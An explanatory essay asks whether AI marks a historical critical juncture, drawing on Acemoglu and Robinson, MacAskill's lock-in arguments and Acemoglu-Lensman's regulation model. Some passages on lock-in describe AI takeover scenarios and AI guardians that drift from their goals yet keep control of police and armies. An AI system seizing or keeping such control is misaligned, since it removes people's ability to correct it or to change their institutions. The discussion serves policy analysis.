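The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". The term includes important technologies such as electricity, and they expect AI to change society over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when people and organizations rearrange what they do around the technology. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden improvement in models does not produce an equally sudden change in hospitals or courts.

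Narayanan and Kapoor also answer recent progress this way. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and says that we cannot tell whether a product is useful by evaluating a model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defends the thesis against common misreadings and compares it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their argument into a book planned for 2027.

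Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, thinks AI belongs to the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. In a March 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, she compares it to plastics, which changed industries from textiles to packaging but arrived midway through the mass-production revolution. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected technologies, usually with a cheap new input and new infrastructure, so no single invention can be one. The essay predates models that can complete a day's work, and it was still listed first in Perez's *Articles and Blogs* in mid-2026.

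Her view still leaves room for a critical juncture. She also classes electricity as one branch of an earlier revolution in steel and heavy engineering, although it changed nearly everyone's life. More importantly, she thinks governments have to build new institutions in the middle of a revolution. She compares the present to the 1930s, when bold policies prepared the way for the welfare state. On her account, important institutional choices are due now even if AI did not start the revolution.

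Acemoglu himself expects AI to change the economy gradually. In 2024 he predicted that it would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. When Cowen asked him in July 2026 whether he would revise this prediction, he said models had advanced faster than he expected but useful applications had been slow to appear. He would raise his estimate, though not radically. He added that AI agents might produce many ready-made applications for smaller businesses within two or three years, which would change the outlook. In June he had told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence. Such AI looks less remote after METR's November report, which found that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

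The economic data still fit gradual change fairly well. Individuals have taken up AI very quickly, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* reported in November that output per hour had grown only 2.1 percent from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

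Slow economic effects do not rule out a juncture, because the choices can come long before their results. The second serfdom began about 150 years after the plague, and French reforms in Germany had no visible effect on growth for decades. A slow process would count against a juncture if governments could keep correcting their mistakes. Reformers could then add new rules to old ones and turn existing agencies to new purposes, and no decade would matter much more than the others.

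### Labor after the plague and after AI

The Black Death made labor scarce, and western European peasants used that scarcity to bargain for their freedom. AI may have the opposite effect, because it supplies a substitute for labor.

In the earlier illustration of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker's output sold for 20 and she could earn 8 elsewhere, so the gap that makes coercion worthwhile was 12. Suppose a machine can now do the same work for 5. No employer will pay her more than 5, and her alternative may fall to 3 because other employers have the machine too. The gap would then shrink to 2, leaving employers little reason to coerce her or to bargain with her. Similarly, a lord who could bring in the harvest without peasants would not have chased runaways or granted the village a charter.

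*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence in this way without a sudden AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes what people see and believe, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI systems come to run an efficient bureaucracy without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes effectively irreversible.

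If AI replaced human labor, it would weaken several supports of what Acemoglu and Robinson call the virtuous circle at once. Workers can strike, taxpayers fund the government, and soldiers can refuse orders. This gives them de facto power, and British rulers extended the vote partly because they feared it.

The loss could also happen in every country. In the earlier example of two societies, a shock like this would put the tipping point above both, and both would end at 0. Comparing countries would then miss the most important effect, because the countries would not diverge.

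Many economists expect labor to remain valuable. Cowen argues that automation has been the source of shared prosperity since the Industrial Revolution, and he cites research on France up to 2019 that found no harm to labor's share of income. Acemoglu agrees that wages can rise, but he gives much of the credit to new tasks technology creates for people. He says these tasks account for 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today. He thinks automation alone reduces labor's share, and that nothing guarantees enough new tasks to offset this.

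The optimistic argument is strong as long as people can do some valuable things better or more cheaply than machines. Kulveit and colleagues consider a future in which AI surpasses human experts across many connected fields, and past experience is a poor guide to such a future. Even then, people could earn something by doing work that there weren't enough machines to do, but it might not be much.

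Workers could lose political influence even if their wages rise. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then doubles output to 200, and labor's share falls to 40 percent. Workers' income rises by a third to 80, while owners' income triples to 120. If both groups spend a tenth of their income on politics, workers go from outspending owners 6 to 4 to being outspent 12 to 8.

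How far labor's share has fallen depends on the measure. Cowen told Acemoglu that the US share had gone from 62 percent to 60, counting pay in company stock, which he called "hardly a tragedy". *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, published by the International Business Times in December 2026, puts pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI cannot have caused all of the decline. In his lecture, Acemoglu attributes 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation, most of it long before ChatGPT.

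Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as protest or a change in public opinion. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If he is right, the critical juncture could come before transformative AI does.

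History supports the first objection, since workers and farmers did organize against the large industrial companies. But they could withhold their labor, a power AI might take away. Opposition would then have to rely more on votes, courts and protest, which work best while governments still depend on their citizens.

### Four institutions

AI's legacy is still unknown, but we can already ask which institutions are unusually open to change.

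The labor market shows few signs of a brief opening. Thousands of companies decide how to use AI, and no small group could decide for them all. Their decisions may still differ by country. Acemoglu told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks that American companies did not. AI could cause similar differences, but probably over many years. Policy drift will probably contribute. For example, a government that relies on taxing wages will collect a smaller share of national income as labor's share falls, even if nobody changes the tax code.

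Political campaigns have adopted AI very quickly. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* reported that spending on such ads in the November 2026 US midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. This changes how candidates try to persuade people, but not who may vote or whether the losers leave office. Johnson and Acemoglu are more concerned about what digital technology does to public debate. Acemoglu would let people say what they like but regulate the algorithms that decide who sees it. These problems are serious, but they developed over years of social media use and do not point to a short period of unusual choice.

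State coercion is a stronger candidate. Rulers have always needed many people to obey them in order to use force. The Finnish revolt of 1932 failed partly because the army stayed loyal to the government and the rebels went home. AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

An elite may refuse a new technology, as it may refuse a reform, because it could lose power as a result. Acemoglu adds in his lecture that it may instead try to control the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite receives 10 a year and values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If it lets everyone use a new technology, it will receive 14 a year, but there is a 50 percent chance that it will lose power after the first year and receive only 4 a year from then on. Refusing is worth 100 in total and accepting only 95, so the elite refuses. Keeping the technology to itself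 and using it partly for surveillance may be worth more. If that brings in 12 a year and reduces the chance of losing power to 10 percent, it is worth about 113.

Russian and Habsburg rulers resisted railways and factories because they expected unrest to follow. They would have had much less reason to resist a technology that also helped them watch their subjects. The important decisions about AI may attract little attention. A few officials could decide whether the police may use AI to pick out suspects, or whether a weapon may select its own targets. If other agencies then built their work around such a rule, it could be as hard to notice at the time as Article 177 was.

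The regulation of AI companies best fits the signs of a critical juncture. Governments disagree about the main risks, so they are considering very different rules. In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI. That November, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* that President Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation". A few people also have unusual influence. Johnson asks whether we want "1 or 2 or 10 people" to drive the discussion about what AI is for.

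One sign of a critical juncture is missing, because the companies that could block new rules are not weak. Johnson says the largest technology companies have unparalleled power, prestige and access. It is also uncertain how long a few companies will control the best models. Cowen points out that many large American corporations already use open models, often Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run. Acemoglu sees a roughly 30 percent chance that models will be so easy to copy that most of the profits go to chip makers or application developers. Rules for a handful of model developers would then matter much less.

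### Which differences would matter, and how could we tell?

If the theory holds, the differences to watch are those that affect who can claim a share of the gains from AI and who can stop others from using it against them. One is whether companies redesign jobs or simply cut them, and Germany and Japan may do better at redesigning them than the United States. Another is where a government gets its revenue, because a government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies needs its citizens less than one that depends on taxes from their wages. It would also matter whether courts can restrict surveillance, and whether several competing organizations control capable AI or just one does. Before the plague, German cities won concessions more easily where they could play several rulers off against each other.

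Political alliances may also matter. According to *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026), Acemoglu argues that parts of the college-educated population and the technology sector in the United States have formed a coalition that ignores the economic priorities of less educated people. Governments might respond differently to the same job losses in a country where those people have more say.

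Several of these differences are already large. If the United States grows much faster than a country where most people are offline, we will learn little from that about the effects of small institutional differences. A better test would compare countries with similar incomes and similar access to AI. Researchers could record now how many workers unions represent, how governments raise revenue and what limits courts put on surveillance, and publish predictions based on these records. This would also answer the complaint that the theory can explain any history after the fact.

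If labor's share of income falls mainly in countries where workers already had little say, and it had not been falling faster there before, the theory would gain support. A similar fall under all kinds of institutions would fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument better. If the share just continued its earlier trend, AI would look like a late stage of computing. Political rights can be compared in the same way, and they matter more to the theory than wages do.

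Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI itself represents a break with the past:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform;
- whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labor markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or change overwhelms them within months.

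The evidence on the second test is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. The next month, the lab's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

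These tests measure how fast the technology is changing, not whether it shifts power. A very fast technology could leave the same people in control, while the mechanical cotton picker, a slow one, helped remove the people in control of the American South.

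## Would the results of an AI juncture be harder to reverse?

Even the planters of the American South, who rebuilt their power after losing a war, lost it permanently within a century. Other regimes changed course after a ruler died or a foreign fleet arrived. In the earlier example of two societies, events like these can push a society back across the tipping point. Their timing is unpredictable, but so far such an event has usually occurred eventually.

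The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, that AI could end most of these pushes. People who wanted to control the future have failed partly because they died, could not determine the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes after their deaths. They also faced unexpected events, rebellions and foreign rivals. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove all these obstacles. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

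His argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any task a person can, followed by very rapid technological progress. If AI turns out to be a normal technology that spreads over decades, much of the argument does not apply.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2023) defines lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. The outcome is quite uncertain before the event, and afterward far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance. Suppose ten political systems each have a 10 percent chance of eventually dominating the world, and after a war two of them have 49 percent each. The war was a lock-in event, even though nobody knows which of the two will win and the winner may keep changing its laws. Human extinction would also be a lock-in event.

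The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as making key features of civilization almost impossible to change. That excludes a ruler who could change course at any time but never will, and MacAskill considers such cases central. The newer definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and would still listen to a new argument, a weakness that Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge.

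MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because uncertainty can fall by any amount, which leaves no clear line between lock-in and other path dependence. In a note to *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, he adds that "lock-in" confused readers of his drafts and could make people underestimate the value of smaller changes in direction. He calls an effect persistently path dependent if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. A gap between two countries that lasted 300 years would strongly support Acemoglu and Robinson's theory but would be too short to meet MacAskill's second condition.

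### Control over the future

MacAskill's main mechanism is an institution enforced by AI. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AI to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes and stop anyone from building disloyal systems.
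3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions, which have learned from experience, still have the same goal.

Copying also protects against random errors. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. This part of the argument is solid, but it is much less certain that anyone can solve what AI researchers call the alignment problem and give an AGI the intended goal in the first place. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant government could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to solve this problem.

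Such a government would also have to prevent rebellion. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, which comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the yearly figure would be about $2,400 after 20 years. They expect far less surveillance to be enough.

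The political conditions are hard to meet as well. Someone must gain lasting control of a territory, and rivals must be unable to take it. Two countries could also enforce a treaty this way, but each would need to verify that the other's police and military AI obeyed it.

The same people could stay in power for longer if medicine stopped aging or if rulers could be copied as digital minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". The Soviet case supports him, since Gorbachev's reforms followed the deaths of three elderly leaders in less than three years. But Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that, without aging, the average dictator would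 stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a long life would mainly help those who had already dealt with coups and rebellions.

Values can outlast people if one generation can design the next. Most future minds may be AI systems whose developers choose their preferences, and parents might someday choose some of their children's. A dictator who controlled this process would not need much surveillance, because citizens would sincerely support the regime. A democracy could also entrench its values this way if most people wanted their successors to share current moral views. In either case, designers would need the technical ability to instill lasting values and enough political control or agreement to prevent others from creating minds with different ones.

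A milder version could come much sooner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a society in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, values set by the developer pull different subcultures toward a common center, and social norms can change more slowly, though they don't stop changing.

People might also modify their own minds to make a belief or loyalty permanent. A believer could choose to be forever certain of a religion, or a party member could prove loyalty by making it irrevocable. This would require a much better understanding of how brains or digital minds store beliefs. It would matter for politics only if many people did it or if those who did held power for a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a related danger in which countries use AI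 to make irrevocable threats of retaliation.

### An end to outside disruption

Even a government with complete control at home can lose a war or copy a more successful neighbor. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853. A global concentration of power would remove this outside pressure. Such a concentration would probably require one group to turn a lead in AI into overwhelming military or economic strength before others could catch up, steal the technology or unite against it. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development. He accepts that a world dictator might later give up power, but thinks few would want to.

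Power could also stop shifting in a world with many independent states if defense became permanently easier than attack. In the past, periods when defense was easier ended when someone invented a better weapon. MacAskill thinks space might be different because an attacker would have to cross light-years in view of the defender, who could surround a star system with dust that would devastate fast-moving ships. Whoever first claimed the stars might then keep them, so the rules for dividing them up would matter enormously. For that to happen, defense would have to stay easier until no major weapons were left to invent, and governments would have to let the first claims stand. Even then, ideas could spread between societies whose borders never moved.

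### Lock-in escape velocity

A government does not need all of this technology at the start. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

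Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of these stages. It then has a 35 percent chance of lasting about 10,000 years, compared with practically zero if it faced a 10 percent risk in every decade. Even with a 90 percent chance at each stage, it would almost certainly fall eventually, since its chance of surviving 1.3 billion years is only about 6 percent and keeps shrinking after that. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of surviving every future stage is about 81 percent.

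In general, if h(t) is the risk of collapse per year at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

A regime can last forever only if the integral of its risk of ending stays finite as T grows. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/t, which is roughly what happens when only the length of the stages doubles, is still too high because its integral grows without limit.

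In the earlier example, countries moved between dictatorship and democracy. If AI prevented dictatorships from ending, and democracies still had a 0.5 percent chance of collapsing each year, 78 percent of countries that started as democracies would be dictatorships after 300 years. The share would keep growing because the remaining democracies would face the same risk every year and none that collapsed would recover.

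### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, the variance is 2,500. It would fall by a third if events this century changed the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. The expected variance would also fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged.

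MacAskill's estimate of one third is a judgment. He supports it with his arguments about the mechanisms and with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 90 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2100, but he does not calculate it from them. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Someone who accepted that every mechanism is possible could still reasonably choose a much smaller number.

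### Do the effects wash out?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nothing we can do now has a predictable, non-negligible benefit a billion years from now. If the chain of effects from an action has a 50 percent chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is far below one in a trillion. Even if people locked in good values with only a 1 percent risk of losing them every million years, the chance of keeping them for a billion years would be about 0.004 percent.

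These calculations assume a constant risk, whereas MacAskill argues that the risk could keep falling. But in *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson cites a 2023 study which found that premodern states became more fragile as they aged. MacAskill could fairly reply that those states depended on mortal officials and limited information, but then his crucial assumption, that the risk could keep falling, has no precedent.

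MacAskill also argues that many people who expect effects to wash out make an inconsistent exception for AI takeover. An AI that took over would probably build a civilization of its own, so anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future already thinks we can predict which civilization would be better. The argument does not apply to Schwitzgebel, who doubts we can know even whether human extinction would be bad over such a long period.

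A billion years is the wrong test for politics. An AI-enforced dictatorship that collapsed after 500 years would not be a persistent effect in MacAskill's sense, but it would have lasted longer than the second serfdom and longer than the life of anyone alive when it began.

### Would competition continue?

Hanson (2022) objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members, but their values change. Software can be copied perfectly, but programmers keep altering it until it becomes so tangled that they replace it. Many immortal beings could also keep competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI or organization rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. The wide use of open models supports him for now, since it makes a decisive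 lead harder to keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues that technology could plausibly remove some sources of change, such as aging, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge, but might not remove competition between societies. Competition could still end if one society gained a lead worth centuries of progress, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements there were easy to defend. He does not claim to know whether any of this will happen.

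Continued competition could also lead to lock-in. Karnofsky describes a world in which competition constantly rewards the most aggressive and hardworking digital beings until they are nearly the only ones left. That outcome would be predictable even though no government had planned it and no regime was secure, so it would count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition. The prospect of continued competition is therefore more reassuring about permanent dictatorship than about losing control over the course of history.

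Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition and give humanity time to reflect could become the permanent ruler. He later qualified his view that large governments decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world government that chooses policies by using betting markets to predict which would best achieve its goals. He thinks such a government might be quite good at stopping rivals from emerging if its goal were to preserve itself.

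### Would AI be a reliable guardian?

An AI that enforces a constitution has to learn about a changing world, and learning may change its values. People do not seem to keep their values separate from their habits and beliefs, and AGI may not either. The majority vote among copies described earlier corrects only independent errors, so it does not help if all the copies share the same flaw.

A fixed constitution would also be subject to policy drift. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore preserve whole minds, not only a text, and ask them about new cases. Several copies of the original mind could hear the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Other systems would supervise the ones that had learned the most, which the institution would frequently reset to an earlier state. If certain arguments still changed the guardians' values, a very cautious institution could ban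 those arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

That last resort could make a society stable but less able to cope with dangers its founders had not foreseen. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about a stable civilization lasting millions of years on Earth than about one lasting trillions, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of changing values. Most of the methods they describe are proposals for systems that do not exist yet.

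If the guardians failed, people would not necessarily regain control. When the human officials who enforce a constitution stop obeying it, it loses its force and other people can write a new one. But AI systems that had abandoned their original goal might still command the police and the army, and they could use the same copies and surveillance to protect whatever they had come to value instead.

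## When do safeguards matter most?

A safeguard is a law, institution or technical measure meant to preserve human influence and limit harm as AI advances. If AI could lead to lock-in, governments cannot count on being able to add safeguards once the results are clear. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has different implications for the periods before, during and after a shock, though it does not give reformers a timetable.

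### Before, during and after the shock

A society responds to a shock with the institutions it already has. Safeguards are often easiest to introduce before the shock, because few people know whether they would lose from them. The governments that agreed to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome might have resisted it if they had foreseen how much it would strengthen the European Court. But an early safeguard can decay before anyone needs it. In the earlier example of two societies, about half of an early push had disappeared by the time the shock came.

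Doing nothing at this stage leaves laws written before AI to determine how people use it. Nagar and Eaves cite a European Commission survey in which firms named legal barriers, such as liability, among the main obstacles to adopting AI. Old rules can therefore hold back useful applications as well as let harmful ones through.

Choices have the most effect during the shock, but officials have to make them quickly, while the groups that stand to gain are already bargaining. Afterward, those groups can block reform, so the same change takes much more effort.

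Even a well-timed safeguard can fail. In the American South, freedmen gained their rights when the planters were at their weakest, but the planters kept their land and later took most of those rights away. A safeguard lasts longer if some group has both a reason and the power to defend it.

Timing matters most for safeguards on the use of force, because a parliament can no longer impose them once a ruler has weapons that nobody else controls. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that governments get military AI from several providers, have several branches of government oversee it, and require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup.

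Scholars disagree about how much the outcome of a critical juncture depends on earlier conditions and how much on choices made at the time. For AI, this is partly a dispute about whether reformers should strengthen courts and tax systems now or have a finished bill ready for the few people who will decide. Gradualists would have reformers amend existing laws year after year and worry less about missing a particular moment.

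### The case for waiting

The main argument against acting early is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is expensive. In the theory of critical junctures, late change is also difficult, but the emphasis is more on who holds power than on the cost of change. The dilemma adds that people acting early may choose the wrong rule.

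In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses the dilemma to explain the positions of Anthropic, the AI company he runs. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, including one in California in 2025. In 2026, after its Claude Mythos Preview model revealed serious cybersecurity risks, Amodei called for binding rules like those for aircraft.

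This sequence is sensible if a government can still pass binding rules when the evidence arrives. Amodei himself worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. The companies also became much richer and more important to the economy while everyone waited for evidence.

A bad early rule may be hard to remove, because the feedback that protects a good safeguard can protect a useless one just as well. Suppose a law requires a particular safety test, and a small industry grows up to sell it. If researchers later find that the test misses the most dangerous behavior, the firms that sell it will still want to keep it, and so may developers whose models pass it easily.

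### A numerical illustration

The following illustration uses invented numbers. If a government acts now, it has a 50 percent chance of getting a safeguard adopted. If the safeguard is adopted, there is a 60 percent chance that its design is right. If the government waits, the companies will have more power to block the safeguard, so the chance of adoption falls to 20 percent. Regulators will know more by then, so the chance that an adopted safeguard has the right design rises to 90 percent. An adopted safeguard with the right design is worth 1.

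If a wrong rule is harmless, acting early is better:

- Act now: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- Wait: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

If a wrong rule costs as much as a right one gains, waiting is better:

- Act now: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10
- Wait: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16

The two options are equally good when a wrong rule does two thirds as much harm as a right rule does good. The harm from a badly designed disclosure requirement is probably well below that level, since it would mostly waste staff time. The harm from a ban on a whole class of models could be far above it if the ban also stopped medical research.

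The case for acting early depends on power shifting. If the chance of adoption stays at 50 percent, as it might if change is gradual, waiting is better than acting early both when wrong rules are harmless (waiting is worth 0.45) and when they are costly (0.40).

The comparison also assumes that the government gets only one attempt. Suppose it can try now and, if it fails, try again later with the same chances as if it had waited. Even when wrong rules are costly, trying now is then worth

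0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.18

which is slightly better than waiting. This no longer holds if the first defeat discredits the idea or prompts its opponents to organize.

### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a version of this problem in which society learns about a danger over time. In its model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

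In the main version of the model, the damage in each sector is at least as large as the output the technology produces there. A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector adopt the technology only if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. It depends on the probability μ that a disaster is coming, the rate λ at which it would arrive, and the chance η that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds the future output the sector would lose to the damage it would suffer. In it, δ is the sector's damage rate, ρ is the discount rate, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

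Each year that passes without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, that probability starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster does happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The planner should therefore allow the technology in the least dangerous sectors first, and in the others as confidence grows.

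Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to delay adopting it in the most dangerous sectors. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the formula implies that the safest sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If it adds 1.8 points, the safest should adopt it after about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. The wait is longer because a fast-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

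Private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms in safer sectors use the technology freely but makes those in the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date.

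The model supports early restrictions that governments relax as evidence comes in, rather than waiting or making permanent rules. But it assumes that the planner is as powerful in year 40 as in year one, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu's work with Robinson suggests that this assumption is the most likely to fail. If each new use of AI makes its owners harder to regulate, slow adoption also helps preserve the ability to regulate them, a benefit the model leaves out.

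Other assumptions could make the recommended path too slow. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, but Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The model also contains only one economy, so no rival country can move ahead while the planner waits. The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and people have taken up AI much faster than on either recommended path.

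### How to make a safeguard last

A government that expects power to shift will want its safeguards to survive the shift. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss how to design stable institutions, and their framework suggests two methods.

One kind of safeguard relies on people's fear of what would follow a change, like the king's fear of full democracy in the earlier example. Suppose AI companies would gain 3 from the repeal of a testing law, but the law also replaces a patchwork of state rules, and they would lose 5 if those rules returned. They would have no reason to ask for repeal. The protection lasts only as long as the companies expect the state rules to come back.

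A supermajority requirement is more direct. In the earlier example of voting weights, one society gave its elite 45 percent, merchants 30 and workers 25. Merchants and workers together had 55 percent, enough to adopt a safeguard. After the export boom the elite had 53 percent and could have repealed it alone. If repeal had required two thirds, the elite would have needed the support of either merchants or workers. If it had required three quarters, the workers' support would have been too little, and the elite would have needed the merchants.

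The same threshold would also have prevented merchants and workers from adopting the safeguard. Reformers with a narrow majority would therefore want a safeguard that is easy to adopt and hard to repeal, but a later majority can usually repeal an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment is harder to repeal, but also much harder to pass. The US president's veto has a similar effect, because Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override it. A president can veto a new AI law or the repeal of an existing one, but the existing law has this protection only while a president who supports it is in office.

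Lebanon shows the danger of fixing a division of power that later stops matching the population. Under the National Pact of 1943, the president was to be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians also received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census. The Muslim share then grew, but Lebanon has not held an official census since 1932. Christians and Muslims were given equal numbers of seats only under a 1989 agreement, after 14 years of civil war. The war had other causes, including the conflict over Palestinian armed groups, but the Pact left few peaceful ways to adjust the division of power.

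In Poland's parliament, the Sejm, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. This rule, the liberum veto, protected nobles against a strong king, but it also let a foreign government block a reform by bribing one deputy. If each of 180 deputies had a 1 percent chance of using the veto, a session would have had about a 16 percent chance of finishing its work. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

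Both rules began as safeguards against domination, and both became harmful and hard to escape when circumstances changed. AI could change circumstances much faster than population growth did in Lebanon, so making a rule very hard to change requires an unusually strong reason. There may be such a reason for a ban on giving one person sole control of an army, but probably not for a technical definition of a dangerous model.

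### Rules that can change

A review clause requires legislators to reconsider a law after a fixed time. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson's argument that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and proposes similar limits for major new laws and institutions. The limit could be set in years, or in computation so that reviews would come sooner if AI progressed faster.

Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and those took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, starting with temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

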